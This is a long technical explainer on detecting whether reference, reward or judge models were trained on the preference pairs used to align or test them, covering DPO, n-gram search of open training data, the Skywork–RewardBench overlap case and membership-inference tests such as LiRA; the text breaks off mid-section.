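# Detecting Whether a Reference or Judge Model Has Already Seen the Preference Data

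## The models involved, the data, and what it means to have seen it

Each entry in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response a person, or increasingly another language model, considered better. Developers use this data to align language models, or train them towards the behaviour people want, and to test the models that score responses. Both uses require a model to supply a score or a baseline for the comparison. If that model has already trained on the same comparison, its output partly reflects that training, and the developer may misread the result. Outsiders often cannot check for this because most developers do not publish what their models trained on.

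The best-known related problem is benchmark contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training corpus and its score then overstates its ability. Preference data is more complicated because several models handle each entry in different ways, and a model can see one part of an entry without the others.

### One pair on its way through training

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. For example, if the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?", the chosen response might be "Air scatters blue light more strongly than red light, so blue reaches the eye from every direction," and the rejected response "The sky is blue because it reflects the colour of the oceans." The label is a single bit that records which response won, and it can't be interpreted without the texts.

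*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied a three-step training recipe to OpenAI's GPT-3, and later pipelines use variations of it. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 13,000 prompts, which trains the model to reproduce a good answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the sky question and its chosen response are in the SFT data, training raises the probability of the chosen response, but it doesn't use the rejected response or the label.

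The second step, on 33,000 prompts, trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r(x, y). Training fits these numbers to the labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = exp r(x, y⁺) / [exp r(x, y⁺) + exp r(x, y⁻)] = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives the scattering answer 1.5 and the ocean answer 0.3, the difference of 1.2 becomes a 77% chance that the scattering answer is preferred. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the probability, because it depends only on their difference.

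In the third step, reinforcement learning, the policy (the model under training) writes its own response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and training shifts the policy towards responses with high scores. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. The policy π maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x) )

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, and β sets the weight of the penalty. This step uses at most the prompt from the sky pair. The 31,000 reinforcement-learning prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' work had no human labels, so the labelers' preferences could reach the policy in this step only through the reward model's scores.

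Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has a known best solution, which one can rearrange to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. The loss for a single pair is then

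L = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

Each of the two terms inside σ is the implicit reward of a response, which is β times the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability for it. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), which documents a current pipeline, sets β to 0.1. Suppose the scattering answer has a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −45 under the reference model. Its implicit reward is then 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If the ocean answer has a log-probability of −52 under the policy and −50 under the reference model, its implicit reward is −0.2. The difference of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.40. At the start of training, the policy and reference model are normally identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69.

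The reference model never changes during DPO, but the probabilities it assigns to the two responses in each pair enter the loss and so affect how much that pair changes the policy. The reference model is normally the SFT model. When a public preference dataset is available but the SFT model that generated its responses is not, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute on the chosen responses, so by design it has seen the chosen response in every pair.

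A reference model may also have seen the preference labels, depending on the order of the training stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the checkpoints of several open models, including OLMo 2 7B, which went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and Apertus 1.5 8B, which went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. When a KL-penalised stage follows DPO and uses its starting checkpoint as the reference model, that model has already been trained on the preference pairs and their labels.

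A judge is a language model prompted or trained to read a prompt with one or more responses and return a rating or a verdict. Given the sky question and both answers, it would pick one answer as better. That verdict can be used as the label in a new preference dataset. It can also be used to test the policy that wrote one of the answers or, if a human label exists, the judge itself.

### Forms of overlap

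Overlap means that a model's training data contains all or part of the pair, in exact or near-identical form. The case in the last row of the table is not overlap by this definition, but its effects can look similar to an outside observer.

| What the training data held | In the sky example | Does it give away the label? |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt only | The question, in a list of reinforcement-learning prompts | No |
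| The prompt with one response | The question and the scattering answer, as a fine-tuning example | Not stated, but the choice of response hints at it |
| The full pair with its label | Both answers, the first marked as chosen | Yes |
| A paraphrase | "What gives the sky its colour?" with both answers reworded | Yes, if the preference came along |
| No shared item, but a shared source | Answers to other questions, by the model that wrote the scattering answer | No, but the style may be familiar |

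Researchers disagree on whether the first row is a problem. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) calls it "text contamination" and distinguishes it from "ground-truth contamination", where the answers leak too. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) reserve the word contamination for leaks that carry some signal about the correct answer. They class training on bare inputs as a separate, generally accepted practice that probably still raises scores. The evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) split the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by what had leaked. LLaMA 13B correctly answered 46.5% of the clean questions, 46.9% of those that had leaked with their answers, and only 36.2% of those that had leaked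 without them. The three groups contain different questions, so the last group's lower score may just reflect harder questions.

A model can easily be trained on the text of a preference pair without its label. Pre-training corpora include web pages, which may contain the question and one of the answers. Developers also fine-tune on only the chosen half of a preference dataset, or use only its prompts for reinforcement learning. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, therefore ask separately whether a model was trained on a prompt with a particular response and whether it was trained on the whole triple of prompt, chosen response and rejected response. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise ties the unit of membership to the training stage. The unit is a passage of text in pre-training, a question with its answer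 in SFT, and the triple in preference training, whether the model being trained is a reward model or a policy.

The comparison teaches something that the chosen text alone does not. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the open model family of the same name, gives a clear example. Further fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the preference set lowered the model's results on every task evaluated, while DPO on the same responses, each paired with a response from a weaker model, raised them. The paper's tentative explanation is that the chosen responses were worse than what the model had already trained on, so imitating them made it worse, but the contrast with even worse responses still provided a useful training signal.

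To interpret a judge's test score, we need to know which part of the dataset the judge has seen, not just whether it has seen any. The usual test counts how often the judge's verdicts match human labels on pairs of answers. A judge that trained on the labelled pairs can match by recalling the labels without assessing the answers, whereas one that saw only the prompts has no labels to recall. A judge may also have seen one of the answers without its label. Suppose its fine-tuning set included the sky question with the scattering answer, which made that answer more probable under the judge than the alternative. If the judge's verdicts favour text it assigns high probability, it will tend to agree with the human label without having seen it. If it had instead seen the ocean answer on a web page, the same bias would tend to lower its score.

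The usual safeguard is to search training data for long strings shared with the test set, but this mostly fails to catch paraphrases. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a scan for 8-grams (runs of eight consecutive tokens) and states that it will not find paraphrased or translated items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training items that pose the same task as a test item in different words. In one example, both items call for a function that flattens a nested list, but the test item's solution uses a stack, while the training item's uses recursion, with different variable names and documentation. They found such duplicates in every stage of Olmo 3's data that they searched, including the DPO set, and no single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of them. These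 were coding problems, where "the same task" has a fairly firm meaning. For an open-ended question like the one about the sky, it is harder to say when a reworded pair is no longer the same pair.

A judge model and a preference dataset can share an origin even if the judge has seen none of the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the preference data of Olmo 3. In 125,000 pairs, the chosen response comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the winning and losing models from a pool of 23. If GPT-4.1 then judged the finished model, it would be judging a model trained partly on its own choices, even if it had never trained on the data itself. This can cause a bias that *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines for judges that are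 the same model as the one that produced the data, descend from it or belong to its family. A search for shared text cannot rule out this bias, so the test has to compare the verdicts of related and unrelated judges.

### Membership, memorization and contaminated scores

A text is a member if it was in the training data of the model under test, and a non-member if it was not. Membership is a fact about the data, but it depends on a rule for when two texts count as the same, and these rules vary a good deal. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, call a text a member if it shares at least one run of n tokens with the training data, for a chosen n. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, accept a text as a non-member if fewer than 20% of its 13-token runs occur in the training data; an earlier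 benchmark allowed up to 80%. The non-members in *OLMo-Detect* overlap with the training data by about 5% on average, so some of them would be members under the one-run rule with n set to 13. Short texts can also be missed. The ocean answer has twelve words, so a search for runs of thirteen words cannot find it by itself.

*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) counts a pair as a member only if the trainer drew it at least once during 100 update steps. The non-members were pairs in the training pool that were never drawn. A published dataset list therefore does not fully establish which pairs are members, since a short run may never reach most of the data.

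Memorization is a measurable change in a model's behaviour on an item, caused by training on that item. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measure it for preference pairs as the difference between two averages:

memorization = E[ P(y⁺ beats y⁻) | pair in training data ] − E[ P(y⁺ beats y⁻) | pair held out ]

They trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of a dataset, with each pair included in 20 subsets and left out of five. If the models that trained on the sky pair give the scattering answer a 95% chance of winning and the others give it 90%, memorization is the difference, 0.05. If the others gave it 40%, memorization would be 0.55. High values were rare, and the models ordered most pairs correctly whether or not they had trained on them. The definition is clean, but an outsider with a single finished model and no training data cannot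 apply it.

A test score is contaminated when the model's exposure to the test items has changed it. Membership, meaning that the items were in the training data, does not always change the score, and a score can also rise for other reasons. Palavalli and colleagues continued pre-training GPT-2 Large, a small older model, either on test items or on an equal amount of similar material from outside the test. The two versions performed about equally well on summarization, so much of the apparent benefit of seeing the test items in this experiment came from seeing more text of that kind.

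### How to read a detection result

Membership inference means trying to tell from a model's behaviour whether a text is a member of its training set. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define it as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random sample from some distribution, then flips a coin to pick either an item from that sample or a fresh item from the same distribution. The adversary receives the item, queries the model, and guesses whether the item came from the training sample. In practice, a test scores every item and flags those above a threshold as members. The simplest score is how well the model predicts the item, which can indicate membership because training pushes a model to predict its training data well.

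Suppose a test gives four members the scores 9, 6, 4 and 2, and four non-members 7, 5, 3 and 1. There are 16 ways to pair a member with a non-member, and the member scores higher in 10 of them. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the test ranks a random member above a random non-member, so here it is 10/16, or about 0.63. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.0. If no false accusation is acceptable, the test can flag only scores above 7. It then catches only the member with score 9, for a true-positive rate of one in four.

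With more data, evaluators can fix a small false-positive rate, often 1%, and report the share of members the test catches at that rate. This measures practical usefulness better than the AUC does. Suppose 100 of 10,000 preference pairs are members and a test catches 3% of members at 1% false positives. It flags three members and 99 non-members. Carlini and colleagues found a similar problem with an image classifier, where a test based on prediction error was right 60% of the time overall but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images it ranked as most likely to be members. Comparing figures across papers requires care because the fixed rate varies: Carlini and colleagues use 0.1%, *ReCaLL* (2024) uses 1%, and the benchmark described next uses 5%.

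Examples a model was trained on (members) often leave almost no detectable trace. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) trained the base version of Olmo 3 7B with SFT on 2.15 million examples, DPO on 260,000 pairs and reinforcement learning on 170,000 prompts, holding out randomly selected items at each stage as non-members. The best of 13 detection methods reached an average AUC of 0.558. Shi and colleagues report a best average of 0.68 on OLMo 2, across data from pre-training through preference training, and found curated mathematics much easier to detect than anything else. Both averages are too low to establish that a model has seen a particular pair.

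A test can also flag text that the model never trained on. Zhang and colleagues also gave a simple test two sets of texts, general questions and mathematics problems, neither of which the model had trained on. The test separated them with an AUC of 0.949 because of a distribution shift, a difference in topic, date or style. Anyone who assumed that one set was training data would have mistaken this for accurate detection of training data. Even word-for-word reproduction does not prove that a model trained on a passage. Liu and colleagues found 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly, deleted them from the training data and retrained the model from scratch. The retrained model still completed about 40% of them, because near-copies and fragments remained or because the passage was easy to guess. Under a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the share fell to about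 1%. The scattering answer could easily lead to this kind of error, because the explanation is all over the web and a capable model will assign it a high probability whether or not it trained on the pair.

### Two things called a "reference model"

Papers on alignment and papers on membership inference both use the term "reference model", for different things. In DPO and in KL-penalised reinforcement learning the reference model is the frozen model π_ref in the formulas above, a part of the training recipe. In membership inference, as Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, describe it, the term means a second model that the tester brings in to calibrate a score. The tester divides the probability of a text s under the model being tested, θ, by its probability under the second model, θ_r:

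Λ(s) = P(s|θ) / P(s|θ_r)

A text that is easy for any model to predict, like the scattering answer, then no longer stands out for that reason alone. This second model is better called a comparison model. Feng and colleagues use "reference model" for both this model and the one in DPO, which is understandable because the arithmetic is nearly the same. The implicit reward in DPO is β times the logarithm of such a ratio.

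A comparison model is useful only if it has not seen the text. If it has, its probability for the text also rises, the ratio shrinks, and a member looks like a non-member. The DPO formula, however, does not require the reference model to be unexposed, and the substitute that Rafailov and colleagues train on the chosen responses has seen them by design. A tester who uses a policy's reference model as the comparison model because it is at hand first has to find out what it was trained on.

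## Searching open training data for preference pairs

When a developer publishes a model's training data, anyone can search it for a preference pair. A match is the strongest evidence of overlap, because it does not depend on how training changed the model and anyone can open the matching document to see what it holds. Copies rarely agree to the letter, so most searches look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measure the overlap between a text x of m words and a collection of documents D as

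overlap(x) = 1/(m − n + 1) · Σ 1[ x_i … x_(i+n−1) occurs in D ], for i from 1 to m − n + 1

The bracket equals 1 if the n-gram starting at word i occurs in D and 0 otherwise, so the result is the share of the text's n-grams that occur in D.

The prompt "Why is the sky blue?" has five words, so it contains no 7-grams. A longer version, "Please explain to a young child why the sky is blue", has eleven words and five 7-grams. Suppose the corpus contains a parenting page titled "How to explain to a young child why the sky is dark at night". The three middle 7-grams occur in that title, but the first (starting with "Please") and the last (ending with "blue") do not. The overlap is 60%, although the page is about a different question.

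### An index over trillions of tokens

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) searches a corpus using a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. In the eight-word corpus "the sky is blue the sea is blue", the list begins with positions 8 and 4, where "blue" starts, followed by 7 and 3, where "is blue" starts. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so the program only has to find the first and the last, which it does by repeatedly halving the list. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, that takes about 40 halvings for each end. Reading the whole corpus for every query would be far too slow, and a table that counts every n-gram in advance soon becomes too large. For the same corpus, the table of 5-grams alone would take 28 terabytes.

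The infini-gram index needs seven bytes per token and stays on disk. Building it for 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one machine, and counting an n-gram of any length takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The published indexes cover 5 trillion tokens. Infini-gram can also find documents that contain two phrases at once, so searching for part of the prompt together with part of the chosen response can show whether only the prompt leaked or the response leaked with it.

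Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text in *Infini-gram mini*, which covers 46 terabytes. Counting a phrase of up to ten characters takes less than half a second, but a passage of 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds in the largest corpus. Searching for two phrases together is impractical, and the search misses text that differs only in capitalisation. They searched for benchmark questions and then had a language model sort the documents behind the strongest matches. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus, 83% of these matches contained the question and its answer in the benchmark's own format, and 11% contained the question without an answer. In an unfiltered web crawl from January 2025, the shares were 58% and 30%. Between 1% and 3% were false matches, which came from very short questions. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" matched a page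 of unrelated sentences. Most of the benchmark questions were exam questions, so the shares may be different for preference data, but they show why one should read the matching document before deciding what leaked.

### How much overlap counts as a match

Short n-grams produce false matches. Duan and colleagues measured 7-gram overlap between the held-out and training portions of the Pile, a public training corpus. The average held-out Wikipedia passage shared 32.5% of its 7-grams with the training portion, and the average held-out GitHub code sample shared 76.9%, even though the Pile's makers had removed duplicate documents. A rule that flags any text with more than 20% overlap would wrongly flag the average passage from either source.

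Long n-grams rarely match by chance, but small edits can remove most or all of the matches. For example, a prompt of 32 words can have 20 different 13-grams. If someone copies it and changes the sixteenth word, 13 of the 20 no longer match and the overlap falls to 35%. If they change the eleventh and twenty-second words instead, it falls to zero. The 7-gram overlap would be 73% in the first case and 46% in the second.

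Developers use quite different rules for flagging overlap. *OLMo-Detect* sets its threshold at 20% of 13-grams. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) follows GPT-3's stricter protocol and flags a test item if it shares even one 13-gram with the corpus.

 

The infini-gram paper used a looser rule to decontaminate its evaluation, discarding a training document only if at least 80% of the document's 13-grams occurred in the evaluation set. This reverses the direction of the formula, so a long web page that quotes one test question is kept. The filter removed 0.08% of the documents in the 1.4-trillion-token RedPajama corpus.

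The table applies each rule to the two example prompts, using the formula in its original direction.

| Rule for a match | Sky prompt, 11 words (different question) | 32-word copy, one word changed | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any shared 7-gram | Match | Match | Flags stock phrases |
| At least 20% of 7-grams | Match (60%) | Match (73%) | Flags ordinary text on common subjects |
| Any shared 13-gram | Too short to test | Match | Flags a long text for one shared quotation |
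| At least 20% of 13-grams | Too short to test | Match (35%) | Misses copies with a few scattered edits |
| At least 80% of 13-grams | Too short to test | No match (35%) | Misses lightly edited copies |

Preference prompts are often short, so the 7-gram rules suit them better despite their false matches. In one widely used selection from HelpSteer2, a human-labelled preference dataset, the average prompt has about 21 tokens and therefore only nine 13-grams. Responses usually have hundreds of tokens, so 13-grams work better for them.

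### The Skywork preference set and RewardBench

The best-documented case of overlap in preference data involves RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the chosen response in a pair above the rejected one. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) describes a set of about 80,000 preference pairs that the developer Skywork released in September 2024. Skywork trained two reward models on this set, and the larger one, with 27 billion parameters, took first place on the RewardBench leaderboard.

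Nearly three quarters of the pairs came from datasets made with Magpie, a method for getting a chat model to write its own training data. Chat models receive conversations in a fixed format, with one marker before the user's text and another before the model's reply. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the model only the first marker, so the model continues with what usually comes next, a user's question. The program then feeds that question back to the model to get an answer. To make preference pairs, it samples several answers to the same question and scores them with a reward model. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response.

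A Magpie dataset can overlap with a benchmark even though nobody supplies its questions. Nathan Lambert, who works on RewardBench at the Allen Institute for AI, had thought such a dataset was safe from this. He reported the overlap with RewardBench on GitHub, as natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. His script, adapted from another developer's, lists every run of 7 to 13 words in the prompts of both datasets and treats two prompts as a match if they share any run. It does not compare the responses.

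The script matched 5,402 Skywork prompts to 673 RewardBench prompts, including 233 mathematics problems and 297 programming tasks. Each match is scored by the number of runs of words the two prompts share. The highest score was 2,128, for a prompt proposing a game of "20 Questions" about the user's personality. One unbroken passage of 313 shared words would produce exactly that score, so this match can't be a coincidence, but many of the others could be. On average, eight Skywork prompts matched each affected RewardBench prompt. The model may have written the same question many times, or the prompts may just have shared common phrases.

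Most of the matches came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. Lambert thought Meta had likely trained Llama on some of the prompts. Meta's training data is not public, so this is an inference from the model's output, and Lambert said the origin of each prompt needed more investigation. Xu and colleagues offer some support for the inference. They noticed that Magpie works even on models that were not trained to predict the user's text, and suggested that such models retain an implicit memory of the kinds of instructions they have seen, but did not test this.

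Even if the inference is right, Meta may not have trained on RewardBench itself. RewardBench borrows prompts from older sources, some of which took prompts from Alpaca, a popular fine-tuning dataset. The longest matches are also weaker evidence about Llama than they look, because Lambert's examples are not labeled with the part of the Skywork set they came from. Some may come from HelpSteer2, whose prompts are mostly from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations.

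### What version 0.2 removed

Skywork responded with version 0.2 of the dataset. According to Skywork's model card, this version leaves out 4,957 of the Magpie Ultra pairs, about 18% of them. Liu and colleagues ran Lambert's script on both versions and on two other public preference datasets.

| Preference dataset | Prompts that match RewardBench | RewardBench prompts affected |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 80K, version 0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
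| Skywork 80K, version 0.2 | 445 | 460 |
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |

Version 0.2 removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but about two thirds of the affected RewardBench prompts still had at least one match. Skywork considered the remaining matches scattered and probably harmless.

Retraining on version 0.2 raised the 27-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score from 93.8 to 94.3 and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 92.5 to 93.1. If the overlap had inflated the original scores, the new ones should have been lower. The larger model lost 1.5 points on the hard chat questions but gained 2.0 on reasoning, which includes the mathematics and code where most of the matches were. Removing the remaining matches made almost no further difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that the removed pairs may have expressed preferences that differ from RewardBench's.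 The changes are small, and the retraining also used a validation set to decide when to stop, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the overlap.

A likely reason for the lack of inflation is that only the prompts overlapped. Llama wrote new responses to them, and a separate reward model, ArmoRM, chose the winners. Training on these pairs therefore exposed a model to RewardBench's prompts but not to its responses or labels.

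### Which models have searchable data

A search can rule out overlap only if it covers the data from every stage of training. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI come closest to allowing this. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) accompanies the release of OLMo 2's full training data. Olmo 3 has public datasets for pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. By contrast, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* classes Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 as open-weight only, meaning that anyone can download the models but not their training data.

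Many reward models have only partly open training data. Skywork published its 80,000 preference pairs, but it built its reward models on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 27B, whose training data is not public. Searching the pairs doesn't show what those two models had seen before Skywork trained them.

Training data is worth searching even when its developer says it has been decontaminated, because developers look for the benchmarks they plan to report. *K2-Horizon* scanned its data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches for only the 18 on which it reports results. *Olmo 3* describes a filter that concentrated on the later part of pre-training, where earlier research suggested that memorization is strongest. Spiesberger and colleagues then found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. Outsiders could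 find this mistake only because the data was public, and the Olmo team has since corrected it.

### What a text search misses

An n-gram search can also miss copies with much smaller changes than paraphrasing or translation. Wang (2025) points out in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that a multiple-choice question may no longer match if someone reorders the options or writes "a." instead of "A)".

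Searching by meaning can recover some of these cases. Spiesberger and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They processed 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's data in about two days on eight high-end GPUs, then asked a language model whether the closest matches posed the same task. Between 60% and 85% of the pairs with similarity above 0.8, where 1 is identical, were duplicates. The rest were only on similar topics, so the language model's check is essential. All the standard filters together would have removed only 10.9% of the duplicates they found for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 0.6% of those for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks.

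No search method helps when the data is private. Skywork trained its second generation of reward models on tens of millions of preference pairs that it did not release, and the models' high benchmark scores made Wang suspicious. He tried an indirect test on 154 questions from JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges and reward models. The prompts ask the model to repeat its answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK", but the repetition doesn't affect which answer is right. When he removed this instruction and the repeated letters, the accuracy of the model trained on the most data fell by 13.6 percentage points, from 80.5% to 66.9%. Four related models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The larger drop suggests that the model had adapted to the benchmark's format, but it doesn't establish that the model had trained on the questions, and Wang calls the test imperfect.

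### New prompts for RewardBench 2

Most training data can't be searched, so *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) was meant to be a test that no existing training set could contain. About 70% of its prompts are unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots, collected through the WildChat project. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues also removed any prompts that overlapped with twenty widely used evaluations. Because the questions were unpublished, a reward model was much less likely to have trained on them, although whoever ran the chatbots had already received them.

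Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Overlap between their training data and the old benchmark might explain part of the gap, but the new benchmark is also harder by design. Models must pick the best of four responses instead of two, which lowers the score from random guessing from 50% to 25%, and there are new, difficult subjects such as following precise instructions.

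Comparing the two versions of Skywork's models is more useful, since both were scored on the same new test, RewardBench 2. The larger model scored 75.8 with the original data and 75.3 with version 0.2, and the smaller one scored 73.1 and 71.7. Removing the overlapping pairs slightly raised scores on the old prompts and slightly lowered them on the new ones, which is the opposite of what inflation from overlap would have produced.

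RewardBench 2 has been public since June 2025, so newer models may have trained on it. Wang proposes that some benchmarks keep their data closed. That would make them harder to train on, but outsiders could no longer check whether the test items appear in public training data.

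## Comparing with a model that has not seen the data

People who cannot search a model's training data have to rely on its behaviour. The simplest membership test uses the model's loss on a text, which is the average negative log-probability per token. But a low loss may only mean that the text is easy to predict, like the scattering answer to the sky question. A text from the training data might still have a high loss if it is full of part numbers and unusual names.

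Carlini and colleagues measured this problem by training 1,024 image classifiers on random subsets of one collection, then comparing each image's loss in the models that had trained on it with its loss in the models that had not. Some images had low losses even in models that had never trained on them, while others still had fairly high losses after training, so no single loss cut-off can correctly identify training images of both kinds.

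A comparison model gives each text its own baseline. For a response y of T tokens to a prompt x, the score is the log-likelihood ratio per token:

s(y) = (1/T) · [ log P(y|x, θ) − log P(y|x, θ_r) ]

Here θ is the model under test and θ_r is the comparison model. Suppose the model under test gives the scattering answer an average log-probability of −1.2 per token and gives a reply about repairing an old lathe −2.9. By loss alone, the scattering answer looks more like a member. If the comparison model gives the two texts −1.2 and −3.1, the scattering answer scores 0 and the lathe reply scores 0.2, so the lathe reply now looks more like a member. With natural logarithms, the scores are in nats, and 0.2 nats per token means the model under test gives each token about 22% more probability on average than the comparison model does.

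That 0.2 could still arise without the model under test having seen the text, since the model may simply be better at text about machine tools. To interpret the score, a tester needs to know how much it varies for this text for reasons other than membership.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues estimate that variation by training many comparison models. They call the method the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA. (Membership tests are called "attacks" because they come from research on privacy.) To test a text x, the tester does the following:

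1. Draw many random training sets from the kind of data the model under test was trained on, so that half of them contain x.
2. Train a model on each set, with the same architecture and training recipe as the model under test.
3. Record each model's loss on x. Fit one normal distribution to the losses of the models that trained on x and another to the losses of the models that did not.
4. Compute the loss ℓ of the model under test on x, and divide its probability density under the first distribution by its density under the second.

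Λ(x) = N(ℓ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(ℓ; μ_out, σ²_out)

Suppose the loss on the lathe reply averages 2.00 in models that trained on it and 2.10 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the model under test has a loss of 2.02, that loss is 3.3 times as likely if the model trained on the reply as if it did not. With standard deviations of 0.20, the ratio would be only 1.08, which is almost no evidence. Membership is hard to detect when training on a text changes its loss only slightly compared with the ordinary variation between models.

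The same comparison models can be used to test many texts, because each text is in a random half of the training sets. An "offline" version of the test needs less computation. It uses only models that did not train on x and measures how unusual the observed loss would be for a non-member. In the example with the smaller spread, a non-member would have a loss of 2.02 or lower about 5% of the time. Carlini and colleagues found that, at 0.1% false positives, the offline version caught at most a fifth fewer members than the full version.

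The image classifiers in the LiRA experiments took about six minutes each to train, so it was practical to train hundreds. The text experiment used a small GPT-2 model that was trained for 20 passes over its data. Even with that repetition, LiRA identified only 1.4% of the training examples at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 8.4% on one of the image collections.

### LiRA on pre-trained language models

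In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated whether membership tests do badly on language models because testers skip the comparison models, which take a lot of compute to train, or because there is little to detect. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on subsets of C4, a filtered web corpus. They trained the largest on about 20 billion tokens. Most of the tests used 128 comparison models.

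When the models made a single pass over an amount of data suited to their size, the AUC was 0.592 for the smallest model, peaked at 0.699 for the 85-million-parameter model, and was 0.553 for the largest. The reason for this uneven pattern is not settled. When Hayes and colleagues instead trained every size on the same 8.3 million texts, the test consistently worked better on larger models.

Increasing the number of comparison models from four to 64 raised the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model from 0.594 to 0.678, but going from 128 to 256 made almost no difference. With only four comparison models, a related method called RMIA reached a higher AUC, 0.643. RMIA checks whether a text's ratio is high compared with the ratios of many other texts, which partly makes up for having few models.

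Repetition mattered much more. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its data, but 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. The 140-million-parameter model, trained on a small set of about 524,000 texts, rose from an AUC of 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three.

LiRA's verdicts on individual texts were unstable. It flagged many members with a probability close to 50%, and changing the model under test could flip the verdict. Even among the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 287 were non-members. These results came from using over a hundred comparison models trained on data from the same source, which no auditor of a commercial model could reproduce. Poor comparison models are therefore only part of the problem, at least for models of this size that see each text once.

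### A coin flip inside an official training run

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a model that people use in practice. They chose it because the Allen Institute for AI had published its data, its checkpoints and the random seed that fixes the order of the data. After pre-training on 4 trillion tokens, the model goes through a 50-billion-token "mid-training" stage. Banaei and colleagues repeated that stage from the official starting checkpoint, with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced about 0.2% of the data with their own documents.

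The documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts, formed 7,814 pairs. The two documents in a pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths, and were about equally predictable to the starting checkpoint. A coin flip decided which one went into the training data. The comparison model was the official run, which had seen neither. It is close to an exact counterfactual because it is the same model, trained the same way, without the inserted documents.

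For each document d, the gain is the difference in average log-probability per token between the new model and the official one:

τ(d) = L_new(d) − L_official(d)

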